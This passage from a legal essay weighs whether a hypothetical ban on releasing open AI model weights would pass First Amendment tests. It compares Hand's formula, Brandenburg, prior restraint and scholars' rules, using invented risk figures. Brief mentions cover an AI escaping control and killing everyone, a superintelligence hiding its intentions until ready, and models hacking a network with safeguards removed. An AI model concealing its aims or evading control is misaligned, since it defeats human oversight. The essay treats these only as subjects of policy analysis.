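Those results assume that the ban removes the whole danger, which it would not. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The best Chinese open models are only some months behind the American frontier. If a foreign company published an equally dangerous model six months after the ban, and the risk was spread evenly over the ten years, the ban would prevent one-twentieth of the harm. On the 1% estimate that is 500 deaths, the same as the figure for the harm to speech. The harm to speech would shrink too, since lawful users could download the foreign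 model, so the ban might still pass, but narrowly rather than by twenty to one.

### What goes into the probability

The chance of a catastrophe is the product of several chances. Someone has to make a serious attempt to kill on that scale, the model has to supply something the attackers lacked, and the attack has to work. If each of these has a 10% chance, the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If each true figure is a little more than double the estimate, the true probability is 1%. If each is a little less than half the estimate, it is 0.01%. So two careful analysts who differ modestly at each step can reach probabilities a hundredfold apart and get opposite answers from Hand's formula.

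Testing a model mostly helps estimate one of the three figures, the chance that the model supplies what attackers lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices, found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they could complete a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The result is reassuring about novices using those models, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the considerably stronger models of late 2026.

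The evidence on hacking points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the safeguards, which is relevant because people who download a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of hacking capability, but to estimate the probability of mass death, a court would also need to know who would use that capability, against which systems, and how many people would die if those systems failed.

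Officials defending the ban would probably cite several dangers at once, and these differ enormously in probability. Here are some more invented figures:

| Danger | Added chance over ten years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that shuts down hospitals | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| AI escapes human control and kills everyone | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

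The most likely danger has the smallest expected harm, and loss of control, the least likely, has the largest. Loss of control also has the least evidence behind it, so a judge using Hand's formula would be most influenced by the number closest to a guess. If its true chance were one in 100 million, its expected harm would fall from 8,000 to 80, and the judge would have no way to test which figure was right. A court should at least hold the government to the harm the law names, which here is an attack by people.

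The dangers can also be separated by timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments should act before any harm only where waiting for a first warning would be too late. On this view, takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking with open models does not, because people would see the first attacks and Congress could then hold back the next, more capable model. An engineered epidemic seems to fall in between, since failed attempts might well come first, but the first success could kill a million people.

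### The rules that courts use now

The Brandenburg test doesn't govern the ban, because the ban isn't aimed at advocacy. If a judge applied the test anyway, the company would win easily, because it doesn't intend an attack, and an attack is neither imminent nor likely, even if the 1% estimate is right.

Facilitation is a better fit. The Fourth Circuit decided an important case on it in December 2025, a month before it ordered Al-Timimi's acquittal. Arthur sold manuals and training on explosives. An FBI informant told him that federal agents had been to the informant's house and would probably be back, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to fortify the house and where to put bombs. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a violent federal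 crime.

The judges upheld the law 2-1, according to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025). The majority reasoned that handing the informant finished explosives would plainly have been part of his crime, and that teaching him to make them was functionally no different. The government did not have to prove that Arthur wanted anyone killed, which is a weaker requirement than the intent to further a crime that the Supreme Court described in *Hansen*.

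But a company that posts weights publicly knows nothing about any particular downloader. The majority thought the knowledge rule covered teaching aimed at specified people by someone who already knew of their plans. Another part of the same statute covers information sent to a broad audience, but it requires an intent that the information be used for a violent crime. A company that would be appalled by an attack lacks that intent, so it could publish the weights. The severity of the harm doesn't change this, since the statute requires the same knowledge or intent for a pipe bomb as for a weapon of mass destruction.

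Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, thought that even the knowledge rule went too far. He imagined a professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone planning to attend. He wrote that such a speaker faces punishment because of the listener's intent rather than the speaker's own. The invented ban goes further by restricting the company because of the intentions of a listener who may not exist.

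Supporters of the ban could borrow the majority's comparison, since a model that answers follow-up questions and corrects an attacker's mistakes is closer to a finished weapon than a manual is. But the comparison leaves out a model's lawful uses. Hardly anyone who downloads a general-purpose model wants to hurt people, which is not true of those who ask how to wire a house with bombs against federal agents.

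Legal scholars still disagree about whether weights are speech, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has published articles on both sides. If they are, the ban looks like a prior restraint, because the agency's finding blocks publication in advance. Neither estimate is close to the near-certainty that the Pentagon Papers opinions required, and raising the toll from a million deaths to a billion would not help the government. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a valid prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones." The closest is Warren's order in *The Progressive*. His "disparity of risk" gives a threshold of 500 ÷ 1,000,500, or about 0.05%, practically the same as Hand's.

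Congress could improve the law's chances by turning it into a licensing system with the usual procedural safeguards. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights are speech. In each case the agency would then need to show that a model could seriously help with an attack, which tests can partly establish. It would not need to show that an attack was likely, because Congress would have settled that when it passed the law. A company could respond by citing *Landmark*, where the Supreme Court refused to let a legislature's finding of danger replace a judge's own assessment.

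Under strict scrutiny, preventing a million deaths is a compelling interest, so the case would depend on whether the ban restricts more speech than necessary. A court would consider alternatives, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, or letting the developer publish a version trained without the dangerous material. It would also ask why the law stops an American company while Americans can download a similar model from abroad. Mark and Scher point out that in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) the Supreme Court did not require a perfect fit. The 1% estimate might be enough, but at 0.01% a judge would probably think the ban added too little protection beyond the alternatives.

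A judge who decides that the law regulates what the model does, not what anyone says, will apply intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to pass. The TikTok law survived intermediate scrutiny on the finding that China "might" take users' data. An agency with good test results could probably win with the 1% estimate, and quite possibly with the 0.01% estimate too. Judges who defer to such a forecast let the gravity of a harm make up for its low probability without doing Hand's calculation or stating a probability that anyone could dispute.

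### The scholars' rules, and all of them compared

Posner's discount rate changes little here. At 4% a year, a risk spread evenly over ten years loses about a fifth of its weight, so the expected harms fall to about 8,100 and 81.

Masur's floor gives a clear answer only after someone chooses a period, because a floor alone doesn't specify one. The higher estimate, a 1% chance over ten years, just meets a floor of 1%. But that is only about 0.1% in any one year, so a judge who looked a single year ahead would ignore it. Healy's rule specifies a period of about a year. If his "reasonable chance" means at least 2%, both estimates fall short.

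Volokh's rule gives the most surprising result. A draft of his article, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005), lists three kinds of crime-facilitating speech the government may restrict: speech to a few listeners who the speaker knows will probably misuse it, speech with almost no lawful value, and speech that can cause extraordinarily serious harm. Only the last could cover the weights. In the published article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh (2005) considers multiplying the harm by its probability but rejects the idea because the probability is too hard to estimate for this to be useful in practice. He would tentatively let the government ban explanations of how to build nuclear or biological weapons without asking courts to guess how likely anyone is to use them.

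Critics of Hand's formula usually argue that courts should protect speech because judges can't estimate the probability of harm. Volokh starts from the same difficulty but would let the government restrict speech when the threatened harm is of this one kind. His approach would uphold the ban whether the probability were 1%, 0.01% or one in a billion, because its only limit is the size of the harm.

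He admits that such restrictions would require more unchallenged trust in the government than free speech law normally allows, and that they could backfire by hampering work on defences. His example is a 2001 paper describing a mousepox virus that could overcome a vaccine. The paper advanced science and alerted governments to a real threat, but it also made the threat worse. A ban on weights would prevent more good than a ban on one such paper, because a general-purpose model has many other uses. That is a reason to hesitate before extending his exception, which he described for instructions, to AI.

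The table assumes that the ban removes all of the danger and that the First Amendment covers the model's weights. It also includes Krotoszynski's rule, under which the speech must have caused serious harm or be highly likely to cause it.

| Rule | At 1% | At 0.01% | Can gravity make up for low probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Restrict | Protect | Yes, without limit |
| Posner | Restrict | Protect | Yes, less a discount for delay |
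| Brandenburg | Protect | Protect | No |
| Facilitation | Protect | Protect | No |
| Prior restraint | Protect | Protect | No, although Warren allowed it |
| Strict scrutiny | Uncertain | Probably protect | Partly |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Probably restrict | Uncertain | In effect, if judges defer |
| Masur | Restrict, just | Protect | Only above the floor |
| Volokh | Restrict | Restrict | Probability does not matter |
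| Healy | Protect | Protect | Only down to a "reasonable chance" |
| Krotoszynski | Protect | Protect | No |

### Do the reasons for imminence apply to weights?

The argument for the imminence requirement is that a delay between speech and harm gives opponents time to answer, listeners time to reconsider and the police time to intervene. Publishing a model's weights weakens all three safeguards, but to different degrees.

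Counterspeech does almost nothing, because a person who downloads the weights to plan an attack already wants to attack, and no argument will make the model less useful to them. Second thoughts help a little more, because an attack takes months to prepare and some people will lose their nerve. The police can also still do much of their work in those months, since attackers have to buy materials, find somewhere to work and often recruit help. But the police have very little idea whom to watch after a million anonymous downloads, compared with after a speech to a crowd.

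The other difference is that nobody can take back published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on export controls, concludes that no one can meaningfully control weights after their release. Copies spread to private computers, and anyone can retrain them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model running on its own servers can fix the model or switch it off.

This shows that the government can correct one of the two possible errors more easily than the other, but not that a catastrophe is likely. A supporter of the ban who treats it as proof of a likely catastrophe repeats Warren's mistake in *The Progressive*. The difference between the errors supports a delay better than a permanent ban. Suppose that the two estimates are equally likely to be right, that a year of further testing would show which one is, and that both the risk and the harm to speech are spread evenly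 over ten years.

- Publish now: half of 10,000 plus half of 100, or 5,050 expected deaths.
- Ban for ten years: a harm to speech equal to 500 deaths.
- Ban for one year, then publish if the 0.01% estimate is right: if it is, the total is 50 for the delay plus 90 expected deaths in the remaining nine years. If it isn't, the ban continues and costs 500. The average is 320.

A temporary ban does best, and Hand's requirement that a restriction be "necessary to avoid the danger" also favors it. But the case for it relies on the weak assumption that a year of testing will settle the matter. Tests can show what a model can do, but not how many people want to kill a million others. Officials may also find a reason to renew the ban every year. It would help to set a fixed expiry date and require the government to justify any extension.

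### Whose estimate?

The main argument against using expected harm for AI is that no one can supply a trustworthy probability. A supporter could reply that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a risk and that a judge can average the estimates, but one high estimate can dominate the average when estimates differ by large factors. Suppose that nine experts put the chance at 0.01% and one puts it at 1%. The average is about 0.11%, or roughly 1,090 expected deaths, so Hand's formula allows the ban only because of the tenth expert's estimate. That is the right result if the tenth expert knows something the others don't, but a bad one if the tenth is merely more frightened. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a court would have to cross-examine all ten experts, which no court did in *Dennis*.

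The people with the best evidence also have a stake in the outcome. Officials will run the tests and may classify the results, the advantage Masur warned about. Developers know their own models, but those that sell access would gain from a ban on free competing models. In July 2026, after the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, most of the American AI industry signed a protest letter organized by Nvidia, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. Of the three leading labs, OpenAI and Google were not among the first to sign but joined within days, and Anthropic did not sign. None of this shows that a lab's warnings are false, but a judge should want evidence from people who neither sell models nor enforce the ban.

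Such evidence is easier to get than it was in 1950, because a company that wants to publish weights has the model. It can hire its own scientists, repeat the agency's tests and show a judge any mistakes. This is the best reply that supporters of the ban have to the comparison with *Dennis*, but it covers only what the model can do. A judge would still have to rely on general impressions, as Hand did, to estimate the number of would-be attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds.

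Hand and Vinson were sincere but wrong about the danger of a revolution. Many AI researchers who fear a catastrophe are equally sincere, and their sincerity is equally weak evidence that they are right. In *Dennis*, the government imprisoned the defendants for teaching a political doctrine and frightened others who shared some of their opinions. A mistaken ban on releasing model weights would also do serious harm, though it would not imprison anyone for an opinion. It would deprive researchers and small companies of a valuable tool and give a few large companies power over everyone else's access to it.

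### A ban on an argument

Now suppose Congress adds a second law that makes it a crime to argue that people should publish dangerous models. An engineer writes an essay saying that a few companies have no right to control such powerful machines, and that employees with access to the weights should leak them. The feared harm is the same million deaths.

The Brandenburg test applies in full here because the essay urges readers to break the law. The government could punish the engineer only if the essay was intended to cause an imminent leak and was likely to do so. An essay that addresses no one in particular and sets no date for the leak is protected under *Hess* and *Al-Timimi*. If the engineer instead sent a private message asking one employee to copy a particular file that night, prosecutors would probably charge solicitation.

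Hand's formula might not protect even the essay. If it had a 1% chance of causing a leak, and the leak carried a 1% chance of the attack, the expected harm would be

0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths

Few judges would say that one essay is worth 100 lives, so a court that accepted expected-harm reasoning for weights would need a firm reason not to apply it to arguments about weights. The reason is that an essay can do harm only by changing readers' minds, and other people can change them back. Volokh draws the same line. He would not extend his exception to speech that advocates catastrophic crimes, because he thinks the law might be able to suppress information about catastrophic weapons but not the desire to build them. He adds that advocacy able to start a revolution would have to persuade tens of thousands of people, and would almost certainly also bring legitimate criticism to millions.

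A research paper is harder to classify. If it argues that the risk from open models is exaggerated, it doesn't urge a crime or give anyone a weapon, and the government couldn't restrict it under any of these rules except possibly Hand's. If it describes a new way to train more capable models, Brandenburg still doesn't apply, since the paper isn't advocacy, and an order to stop its publication would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. A paper that contained a working recipe for an epidemic would also be speech, but on Volokh's approach the government could suppress it. A judge could decide that case by reading the recipe, without deciding what the author believes about AI.
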